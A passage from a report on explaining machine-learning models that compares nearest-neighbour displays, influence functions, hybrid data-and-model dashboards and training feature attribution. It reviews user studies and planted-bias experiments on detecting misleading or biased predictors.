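A display can show a few training cases that resemble the one at hand instead of summarising the whole dataset. The computer turns each image *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), usually the activity of one of the model's late layers. It measures the distance ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖ to each training image *x*′ and shows the user the closest ones. Because the distance depends on the model's own features, the neighbours can hint at what the model relies on. If an X-ray's nearest neighbours all share its tag but show bones at different stages of growth, the layer probably represents the tag strongly, although the final prediction may not depend on it.

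*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest cases with heat maps in a study of 320 lay users. Participants saw photographs with the label and confidence given by a standard image classifier, and decided whether each label was right. Half judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 everyday and natural categories, and half judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Depending on their group, they also saw one of two kinds of heat map, the three nearest training images with the predicted label, or nothing more. A further group saw a heat map from a separate program that found the most prominent object without using the classifier.

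Each person answered 30 scored questions. A third of the test images were ones that the model had classified correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial images, in which tiny deliberate changes had fooled the model. The average percentages of correct answers were:

| Additional display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
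| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest images did significantly better than people shown either Grad-CAM or a heat map made without the classifier. The two heat maps gave nearly the same results, which weakens the case for attribution, since one of them contained no information about the model. When the model was wrong, its heat map often still highlighted the main object, but the nearest images often looked visibly different from the photograph. For example, when the model mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the three nearest images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

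On dogs, people shown the nearest images did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. The harm came from the adversarial images, where the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost the same as the true one. Most lay users could not tell the two breeds apart, so they accepted the wrong label. On natural dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown the nearest images scored 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted the model's label whenever its confidence was high enough. All the other groups scored below the automatic rule.

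Two-thirds of the test images had wrong labels, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group scored on the dog images. Everyone, including the heat-map groups, saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The nearest images were therefore better than random examples on ImageNet, but no group saw only model-centric information.

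Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but the results don't suggest that experts do better with heat maps than with nearest images.

The evidence on misleading predictors is indirect, because participants judged whether single labels were right rather than what the model relied on. A person could correctly reject the lorikeet label without knowing why the model produced it. The results do suggest that similar cases will help when users know the subject well enough to see a relevant difference. The selection of cases also matters, since a developer could pick ones that make the model look better than it is.

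### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

A training example that resembles the case being explained may not have affected the model much. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if one training example were removed, without retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from an older statistical technique and used them to debug models and find errors in datasets.

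Let θ̂ be the model's parameters after training on *n* examples, chosen to minimise the average loss, where the loss ℓ(*z*, θ) measures the model's error on an example *z*. The formula for the effect of removing *z* is

change in θ̂ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂)

Here ∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on *z* with respect to the parameters, and *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian measures how sharply that loss curves around θ̂.

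We can derive the formula by giving *z* a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero again, so the parameters shift by about −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂). Each example normally has weight 1/*n*, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. The inverse Hessian makes the shift larger in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

To get the effect on a new case *x*, one multiplies the shift by the gradient of the loss on *x*. Leaving out the constant 1/*n*, the score is

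score(*z*, *x*) = ∇ℓ(*x*, θ̂) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ̂)

This is the product of gradients from the definition of influence scores, with *H*⁻¹ inserted. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive score for the model's own prediction means that removing *z* should make the model less confident in that prediction, and a negative score means the opposite.

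A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. An example is the line *y* = θ*x*, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (2, 6), where someone entered the last value wrongly. The loss is half the squared error.

1. The least-squares slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 26/18 = 1.444. Without the faulty point it would be 14/14 = 1.000.
2. At *x* = 2 the fitted line gives 2.889, so the faulty point's error is 6 − 2.889 = 3.111. The gradient of its loss is −2 × 3.111 = −6.222.
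3. *H* is the average of *x*², which is 18/4 = 4.5.
4. The predicted change in the slope is (1/4) × (−6.222/4.5) = −0.346, so the predicted slope is 1.099.

The formula gives the right direction but only 78% of the true change of −0.444. It uses the curvature with the faulty point included, so it in effect divides −6.222 by 18. Without the point, the sum of *x*² is 14, and −6.222/14 gives the true change. The point's share of the original sum, 4/18, is its leverage. In least-squares fitting with one parameter, the formula's estimate equals the true effect multiplied by one minus the leverage, here 14/18.

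The same calculation for every point gives:

| Point removed | Leverage | Predicted slope | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/18 | 1.469 | 1.471 |
| (2, 2) | 4/18 | 1.543 | 1.571 |
| (3, 3) | 9/18 | 1.667 | 1.889 |
| (2, 6) | 4/18 | 1.099 | 1.000 |

The formula predicts the largest change for the faulty point, but removing the sound point (3, 3) actually moves the slope just as far in the other direction. The sound point ranks lower only because it has high leverage, which makes the formula underestimate its effect by half. A high influence score therefore shows that a record is worth reading, not that it is wrong. Someone who knows what the numbers stand for has to notice that 6 is an odd value.

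A further difficulty is that misleading predictors rarely come from a single record. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group of examples can change the parameters a lot, which makes the approximation inaccurate. They propose adding a second-order term. In the line example, adding a second copy of (2, 6) gives the sound point (3, 3) the largest score. With ten copies, the formula predicts only about a quarter of the effect of removing them all. The copies pull the line closer to the faulty points, so each one has a small error and a small gradient, and the sound points look like the exceptions. For the same reason, a ranking of single images could in principle miss a tag that appears on thousands of X-rays.

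Developers may therefore need groups of examples more than ranked lists. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), based on interviews with six developers and a 31-person study, identifies grouping training examples as one of the tasks that would help them. Koh and Liang found that the approximation could still be informative in deep networks, where the theory behind it does not hold, though researchers dispute how reliable it is there.

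### When the model does not use the flaw

The main objection to data-centric explanations is that a flaw in the data need not produce a flaw in the model, as with the two horse classifiers. In the line example, fitting the same four points by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors gives a slope of exactly 1.000, with or without the faulty point. An inspector who found the faulty value would be wrong to conclude that it had distorted this model.

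Six of Anik and Bunt's 27 participants said that the dataset summaries were not enough to judge whether a system was fair. Three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors affected its decisions.

Defenders can reply that data-centric methods also let people examine the trained model. Influence scores depend on that model, and refitting the absolute-error line without the faulty point shows that the point made no difference. A suspected correlation can also guide a test. Someone who has seen that tagged X-rays tend to come from younger children can collect untagged X-rays of younger children and tagged X-rays of older ones, then count the model's errors on each group. If errors rise sharply in these groups, the model probably relies on the tag or something correlated with it. This reply is convincing for developers, who can run the model on new cases, but it doesn't help a patient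 or job applicant much if they receive only a summary.

Correcting a flaw in the data is also useful, even if the current model doesn't use it, because the next model trained on the same data may. But nobody can investigate or remove every chance correlation in a large dataset, so developers may spend their effort on harmless ones.

The objection is weaker when the data leaves out a group. If a dataset contains no patients over 60, a test on held-out records from the same dataset cannot show how well the model works for them. A doctor who treats older patients has a reason to distrust the model's predictions for them, whichever predictors it uses.

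## The case for showing both

Someone reviewing the hand X-ray model needs to know whether it uses the hospital tag and whether it should. A reviewer who sees only a heat map might assume that the tag marks a specialist clinic and carries real information about the child. A table of tags by age group, on its own, does not show whether the model relies on the bones instead.

The same holds for a biased predictor. An attribution that ranks years out of work among the most important features doesn't show that most applicants with long gaps are mothers. A table of gaps by sex shows that, but not how much weight the model gives them.

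Zhang and colleagues argue that one kind of attribution alone is not enough to understand a model. For biased behaviour, they suggest using feature scores to find the discriminatory pattern, training data attribution to trace it to particular examples, and scores for the model's internal parts to decide what to adjust. This is a proposal for research, and they leave open when the kinds of attribution will contradict one another.

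Showing both explanations can also shorten the search for misleading or biased predictors. A large dataset has too many pairs of variables to cross-tabulate by hand, but crossing the model's five highest-ranked predictors with the outcome takes only five tables. An analyst who sees a suspicious pattern in a table also knows which input to change to test the model. This partly answers the objection that people can only test for faults they already suspect.

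This argument has limits. Even with both displays, the user has to know that a printed tag has nothing to do with bone growth. If a ranking wrongly puts the tag near the bottom, a user who relies on it will skip the one table that matters. Two displays also take more effort to read than one, so whether people do better with both has to be tested.

### The EXMOS experiment

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this in *EXMOS* by asking healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The dataset covered 768 Pima Indian women over 21, with eight predictors such as glucose, body mass index, insulin and number of pregnancies. The team chose it for its faults, which included outliers, more non-diabetic than diabetic patients, and many zeros in several variables. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it classified about 80% of the test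 records correctly.

The researchers built three dashboards:

- The data dashboard listed the share of extreme or unbalanced values in each variable, charted how each predictor was distributed, and graded the dataset's overall quality as good, moderate or poor.
- The model dashboard ranked the predictors by SHAP score and listed decision rules from a surrogate.
- The hybrid dashboard contained all five of these panels.

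All three also displayed the model's current accuracy and how far it had moved since the last version.

Participants could edit the training data manually, by dropping a predictor or moving sliders to exclude values outside a range. They could also pick from a list of detected problems, such as outliers or correlated predictors, and let the software correct them. After each change, the system retrained the model and updated the explanations. Participants had 15 minutes and unlimited attempts to get the accuracy as high as possible, and were told to finish on their best version.

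The 70 people in the analysis were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees who had cared for diabetes patients. The team recruited them through one Slovenian university, and 63 were under 30. Each person used one dashboard.

| | Data | Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved the model's accuracy | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual edits that beat the original accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
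| Automatic corrections that beat it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

According to the paper, the hybrid group was significantly more accurate than either the data group or the model group. The data and model groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102), so the paper's main test does not support its conclusion that data-centric explanations "outperformed" model-centric ones.

The hybrid group also reported the heaviest workload. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how well they felt they understood the system, or in their scores on a quiz about it. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the same research, credits the hybrid with the best results for trust, understanding and improving the model. The statistical tests in the full paper support only the claim about improving the model.

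Another 30 healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard, took part in interviews. Sixteen of the 30 found global model-centric explanations insufficient on their own or could not act on them. One already knew that glucose matters most for diabetes, and added that some specialists consider insulin important while nurses do not. Another saw the accuracy rise and the explanations change after an edit, but could not tell why the model had improved. Six of the ten people using the model dashboard worried that a wrong edit would make the predictions worse.

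Fourteen interviewees said data-centric explanations helped them understand how the system had changed after an edit. One participant wondered about the extreme values and the many zeros: "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system." Data-centric explanations are supposed to prompt this kind of question about whether the records can be trusted. Seven interviewees wanted to know how the data had been collected, which none of the dashboards showed.

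### Whether higher accuracy means fewer bad predictors

*EXMOS* measured accuracy, which a user can raise without finding a misleading or biased predictor. Removing such a predictor can even lower accuracy. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed the misleading header words, their newsgroup classifier scored lower on held-out messages but did better on web pages. If an *EXMOS* participant had removed a similarly misleading predictor, the accuracy on the dashboard would probably have dropped, and the edit would have counted as a failure. The test records came from the same collection of Pima women as the training records, so they could not show whether an edit helped the model with anyone else.

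Participants could also improve the score by trial and error, because the dashboard showed accuracy on the test records and participants kept whichever version scored highest. If the team held out a fifth of the 768 records for testing, a common choice, one more correct prediction would add about 0.65 percentage points. Some of the gains may therefore have come from luck on a small test set, though every group had the same opportunity to benefit.

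The quiz came closer to measuring what users noticed. One question asked which of four predictors the participant would remove to improve accuracy. People with the data dashboard also had to say which of four predictors could harm accuracy, while people with the model dashboard had to read off the second most important risk factor that patients can control. Most of the other questions tested whether participants could read the screen, such as whether they knew what an accuracy of 82% meant. The paper reports only total scores, so readers can't tell which dashboard helped people pick out a bad predictor.

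No group worked without explanations, so some of the improvement in every group may have come from the editing tools alone. The hybrid dashboard also had five panels, while the data-centric one had three and the model-centric one had two. Its users may have done better because the two kinds of explanation complement each other, or because they had more information. Comparing it with a dashboard that gave as much information but only one kind of explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

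The paper's group sizes and percentages are also inconsistent. Its participant table lists 25 people in the data group, 27 in the model group and 18 in the hybrid group. But the 59.25% reported for the data group fits 16 people out of 27, and the 40% for the model group fits 10 out of 25, so the two group sizes were swapped either in the table or in the percentages. The published test statistics for workload and quiz scores match the table, so the true shares were probably 16 of 25 (64%) for data and 10 of 27 (37%) for the model, compared with 16 of 18 for the hybrid.

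A more serious problem is that the hybrid dashboard's lead over the data dashboard appears to miss the study's own threshold for significance, which was set at p < 0.0167 because the study compared three pairs of groups. The reported p-value for this pair is 0.004, from a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone in the two groups by accuracy and calculates a statistic called *U* from the ranks. If groups of 25 and 18 did equally well, *U* would average 225 with a standard deviation of about 41. The reported *U* of 142.5 is about two standard deviations below that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, or about 0.02 if the data group had 27 people. The hybrid's lead over the model dashboard holds up under the same calculation.

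Uneven dropout may have widened both leads. The team recruited 92 people, assigned them to dashboards at random, and excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not complete the tasks. If the original groups were about equal in size, the hybrid group lost about a dozen people and the other two about five each. The hybrid was the most demanding dashboard, so people who struggled with it may have given up, leaving a more persistent group. Under the pessimistic assumption that everyone excluded would have failed to improve the model, the hybrid and data dashboards would have the same success rate, about 52%, and the model dashboard about 33%.

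A follow-up, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, gave all 74 participants a combined dashboard for the same diabetes data. Half could edit the data only manually, and the other half only through automatic corrections. In ten minutes, 84% of the manual group and 67% of the automatic group improved the model's accuracy. Since nobody used a dashboard with only one kind of explanation, the study cannot show whether combining them helped, but it does show that the editing tool affects the result. Participants in *EXMOS* chose freely between the two tools, so differences in their choices may explain part of the gap between dashboards.

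### Marking the part of a training example that mattered

The hybrid dashboard puts the two kinds of explanation next to each other and leaves the user to connect them. Training feature attribution connects them in a single display. It selects the training images that most influenced a prediction and marks the pixels in each one that made it influential. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, developed a version for photographs, which works as follows:

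1. Compute the gradient of the model's error on the test image *x* with respect to the model's parameters, and do the same for each training image *x*ⱼ.
2. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

   *S*(*x*ⱼ, *x*) = ∇L(*x*ⱼ) · ∇L(*x*) / (‖∇L(*x*ⱼ)‖ ‖∇L(*x*)‖)

3. Take a training image with an extreme score and compute how fast *S* changes when each of its pixels changes slightly. These rates of change form the map.
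4. Repeat the third step on about 50 copies of the training image with a little random noise added, and average the maps.

As with simpler influence scores, a positive *S* means that training on *x*ⱼ should reduce the error on *x*, and a negative *S* means that it should increase the error. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents images with unusually large errors from ranking highest for every test image. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, which more often returned odd images that looked little like the one they wanted to explain.

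The third step applies an ordinary gradient map to a training image's influence, showing which of the image's pixels affect that influence.

In a simple linear model, attribution can be exact. Bacha and George consider a model that must learn the rule *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ from training points, only one of which has a nonzero *x*₂. Suppose that point is (0, 2), with outcome 2, and that fitting includes a penalty of strength 1 that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. The fitted coefficient of *x*₂ is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the model predicts 2.4 for the new case (0, 3). Training data attribution traces the whole 2.4 to that one training point, and training feature attribution traces it further, to the point's second feature.

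For a deep network, the map gives only sensitivities, so it shares the weaknesses of other gradient maps. To check whether the maps were still informative, Bacha and George used 1,000 pairs of test and training images from a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20% of each training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the model for one step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The advantage over random pixels shrank when they kept more pixels and was no longer statistically clear at 70%.

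Their main demonstration concerns a misleading predictor that is missing from the image being explained. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to use the square as a sign of a sheep. The test pictures had no square, so the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows.

Bacha and George first applied Grad-CAM to one of these misclassified sheep. The heat map mostly covered the sheep and did not reveal the cause, because the test picture contained no square. They then ranked the training images by their influence on the same prediction. The most influential images showed sheep with red squares, and the heat maps for those images concentrated on the square.

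However, the training images may have helped more than the map. Anyone who saw several influential pictures of sheep, each with a bright red square in the same corner, would probably notice the square without a map. The map should help more when the predictor is inconspicuous, such as a slight difference in contrast between two scanners, but the sheep experiment did not test that. Bacha and George also knew about the square in advance and did not run a user study.

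In a second experiment, they varied how common a patch was. The model had to distinguish dogs, ships and cars, and between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs carried a coloured patch. As the share rose, the model increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the pixels that the maps ranked highest fell inside the patch. The maps therefore tracked the model's reliance on the patch. However, the test pictures contained the patch, so an ordinary heat map might have revealed it too.

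Pixels are also a crude unit, and Bacha and George hope to extend the method to concepts that people can name. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise uses interpretability methods to improve training data attribution.

### Finding planted words in film reviews

The idea came from work on text, where a map should be more useful because users can easily miss the relevant word in a long training example. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) combined several ways of ranking training texts with several ways of scoring the words in them in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They call both kinds of method model-centric because both depend on the trained model. Under this report's definitions, however, the combination is both data-centric and model-centric, because the training texts shown to users are data.

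In one of their cases, highlighting words in the test text can fail to reveal a pattern even though the text contains it. The model classified whether one sentence follows from another, and such models tend to predict that it does whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "the banker is tall" does not follow from "the banker is in a tall building", but all of its words appear there, so highlighting cannot single out the overlap. Training pairs usually also contain words the two sentences don't share, so the pattern becomes visible if the method highlights only the shared ones. The top-ranked word in the training pair was a shared one 38% to 81% of the time, depending on the combination of methods, compared with 17% for a random choice.

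Combining methods did not always help. In another test, a model that judged whether film reviews were positive had learned to use ratings in the text, such as "8/10". Two methods scored only the words of the test review, and the better one placed a rating among its top five words in 78% of cases. The combinations did so in 48% to 99% of cases, so at least one did worse than word scores alone.

The researchers also looked for previously unreported faults. In a model that classified tweets as hateful, offensive or harmless, different training tweets influenced the correct and incorrect predictions, but the researchers could not work out why by reading those tweets. Word scores highlighted punctuation and common words such as "you", and the combined method also highlighted "white" and "trash". Hiding "white" changed the prediction for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, while hiding a random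 word changed it for 1.8%.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then ran a small user test to measure directly whether people could name a misleading predictor. They altered film reviews so that certain words were associated with positive or negative labels in the training data but not in the test data. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "mysterious", into positive reviews. The other two versions used first names and gendered pronouns.

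Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, with a different display and a different kind of planted word each time. For each task, they saw explanations for ten reviews that the model had misclassified, and they could type in new text to see how the model responded. They then named the words they thought were misleading the model.

| Display | Planted words identified | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
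|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only the training reviews mostly gave up early. This is some of the clearest evidence that a raw list of influential examples may help little when the examples are long and the fault is in a single word. The study is also more direct evidence than *EXMOS* for showing both kinds of explanation, because it measured whether people found the predictor.

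The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain, because it comes from only nine people and the paper reports no significance test. The students queried the model more often and worked longer when they used the combined display. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that this display may require more interaction, but the additional queries may have helped the students find more words. The researchers had also given the students a large hint by telling them that the fault would be a link between particular words and the reviews' sentiment.

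The test also left out the simplest data-centric display for this kind of fault, a table of how often each word appears under each label. The researchers excluded such tables because they wanted to explain particular mistakes, and a table is the same for every mistake. But each of the six adjectives was added to roughly a sixth of the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones. A table would probably have made that imbalance easy to see, although it could not have shown that the model used the imbalance.

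## The case that neither helps users who do not know what to look for

Sceptics argue that explanations of a model or its data do little for users who do not know what kind of fault to look for. The nine students who searched film reviews for planted words knew that the fault linked certain words to the reviews' sentiment. An engineer who receives a finished model from another team usually has no such hint.

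Adebayo and colleagues point out that users can expose a hospital tag only by opening a heat map of a tagged image, running a concept test for tags, or ranking training images by their influence on a tagged one. Someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no particular reason to do any of these things, so on this view explanations can help users confirm a suspected problem but rarely alert them to one they hadn't suspected.

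The argument is weaker for common faults, which users can find by chance. If one image in five has a tag, a user who opens ten images at random has about an 89% chance of opening at least one with a tag. The user still has to notice the tag and realise that it matters.

Sceptics of both kinds of explanation would rather inspect the model's predictions directly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people often find real biases this way. Their example is Twitter's image-cropping program, which users discovered favoured white people over people of colour.

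### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on faults they could verify, using hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they altered the training images of one class by pasting on a tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, the altered class was pre-puberty.

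A model may ignore a planted signal, so the team measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the tag that the model placed in some other class, added the tag, and counted how many the model now called pre-puberty:

spurious score = P(model predicts "pre-puberty" with the tag | it predicted another class without the tag)

The study counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class. It left out models in between, so its results concern strong reliance on a signal, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

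The spurious score tests a model's behaviour and separates faulty models from sound ones without any explanation of their predictions, but only someone who has already thought of the tag can calculate it.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The team compared heat maps using a standard index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and typically far below 0.1 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They calculated three measures:

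- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and sound models' maps of an image without a tag. A high score is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the sound model's map of a tagged image with the faulty model's map of it. A variant uses the ideal map instead. A high score is bad, because the map would incriminate a sound model.

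The table gives scores for the tag, using the ideal-map variant for false alarms. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
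| Hands: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs: known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs: cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it. They did much worse with the blur, with known-signal scores of only 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays.

The false alarms are a more serious problem. On the dog photographs, the sound model's maps matched the ideal map almost as closely as the faulty model's did, and with plain gradients they matched it slightly better. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. Even a user who knew to check the tag would still have to add or remove it and watch the prediction.

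Concept tests were less prone to false alarms. When the team tested for the misleading signals, the tests detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When the team tested only for features a radiologist would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly, although that is weak evidence that the results were the same. The team also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

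Influence rankings could even make a faulty model look better. Researchers sometimes judge a ranking by how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. When the test image had a tag, the faulty model's ranking put more tagged images at the top, all from the pre-puberty class, and so did well by this standard. The team calculated influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network, so these results may not hold exactly for the network itself.

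### Whether weak similarity means no warning

The cause-for-concern scores are hard to reconcile with the conclusion Adebayo and colleagues draw from them, that heat maps do not warn users about an unknown tag. Excluding Guided Backpropagation, the scores for the tag on all three collections lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it on their own scale. The faulty model's maps therefore looked quite different from the sound model's, even on images without a tag. Taken literally, that difference is a reason for concern about the model, which is what the measure was meant to detect.

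The conclusion may still be right, because gradient maps are noisy and two sound models might also produce maps that look quite different. A score of 0.37 between a faulty model and a sound one would be a clear warning if two sound models scored 0.8 against each other, but it would be no evidence of a fault if they also scored 0.37. The team trained five models of each kind, so it could have compared sound models with each other, but the paper does not report that comparison for this measure.

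In practice, an engineer also has only one model and no sound version of it for comparison. A difference between the two models' maps helps only if engineers can tell from the faulty model's map alone that something is wrong, and the measure doesn't test whether they can.

Guided Backpropagation's scores of 0.64 to 0.75 fit the paper's conclusion better, but they may have little to do with tags. The paper cites earlier research that found such methods insensitive to a network's later layers, so their maps might look alike for almost any two models.

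Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the existing evaluations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They call for new techniques that can use the information in explanations. But an explanation can contain information that no user would notice, so evidence from users is also needed to determine whether explanations help them.

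### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Some participants were blinded, meaning that nobody told them which fault the model might have, while the researchers told the others about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

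| Display | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blinded participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any display, since their median rating never fell below 3, the midpoint of the scale. Among participants who knew about possible signals, only those shown concept tests rejected it.

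Comparing the sound and faulty models gives a less bleak result. Blinded users of influence rankings rated both models 3, so the rankings may have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Blinded users of heat maps or concept tests rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, which suggests that these displays gave them some warning.

Telling people about possible signals did not widen the gap between their ratings of the sound model and the faulty one. With concept tests, it lowered the median by one point for both models, so the rejection of the faulty model may partly reflect general caution. "Neither helps" is still too strong a summary of this study, at least for heat maps and concept tests, but the evidence for a benefit is thin. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the paper's significance tests compare one display with another rather than the sound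 model with the faulty one.

A deployment rating is also a poor measure of whether participants noticed a bias. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A participant who gave the dog classifier a 3 might have missed the tag, or noticed it and thought it unimportant.

### Predictions without explanations

Sixt and colleagues instead asked people directly which features a model used. They needed images that nobody had prior beliefs about, so they used Two4Two, a synthetic image generator that Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) designed for such experiments. It draws two abstract animals built from eight blocks. Peeky has a pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards.

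The researchers planted two biases. When the legs were in an ambiguous middle position, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour helped the model with the hardest cases. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape gave no extra information in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture varied independently of the animal.

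The team changed one attribute at a time to establish which ones the trained model used. Changing the leg position reversed the prediction in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. Colour and shape also shifted the model's score in a consistent direction, while background and posture did not. The correct answers were therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered, and background and posture did not.

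The main study had 240 lay participants, each of whom saw one of three displays:

- The baseline showed only images and predictions. It sorted 50 images into five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".
- Counterfactual explanations showed how an image would have to change for the model to change its prediction. The network could run backwards, which made this possible. It turned an image into a list of features *z* and scored it as *w* · *z* + *b*. Adding α*w* to the features raised the score by α‖*w*‖², and running the network backwards turned the new features into an altered image.
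- Concept explanations highlighted image regions that matched patterns of internal activity. A program had chosen the patterns that correlated most with the model's score.

After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team analysed 192 responses. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Display | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
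| Images and predictions | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Users given concept explanations did worse than chance. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it often highlighted the whole animal, so they could not tell whether the relevant feature was its colour or its shape.

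The overall difference between counterfactuals and the baseline was not significant (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals did help significantly with colour, the subtle bias that improved the model's predictions, and someone checking a model cares most about faults like that. However, the team had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance. Counterfactuals also misled some participants, because the altered images changed the background very slightly and 12 of the 21 people who noticed thought the change was relevant.

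The study does not fully test the sceptics' claim, because its participants had some guidance on what to look for. They had watched a tutorial on finding relevant features, and the questions named all five attributes, so even someone who would never have thought of colour had to consider it. Even with this help, people often missed the colour bias. In an earlier trial by Schuessler and colleagues, 30 people saw only images and predictions, and 43% identified a colour bias. In the first of Sixt and colleagues' two studies, 49% did.

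### What predictions can hide

The baseline may have done well partly because of the choice of attributes. The model used every attribute that correlated with the type of animal and none that varied independently of it. Participants could therefore get a perfect score by spotting patterns in the pictures, without learning anything about the model.

If an accurate model had ignored block shape, it would still have put most Stretchies in the Stretchy columns. The blocks there would have been rounder, so many participants would probably have called shape relevant. The two horse classifiers pose the same problem. A fair test of the baseline needs an attribute that correlates with the outcome but that the model ignores.

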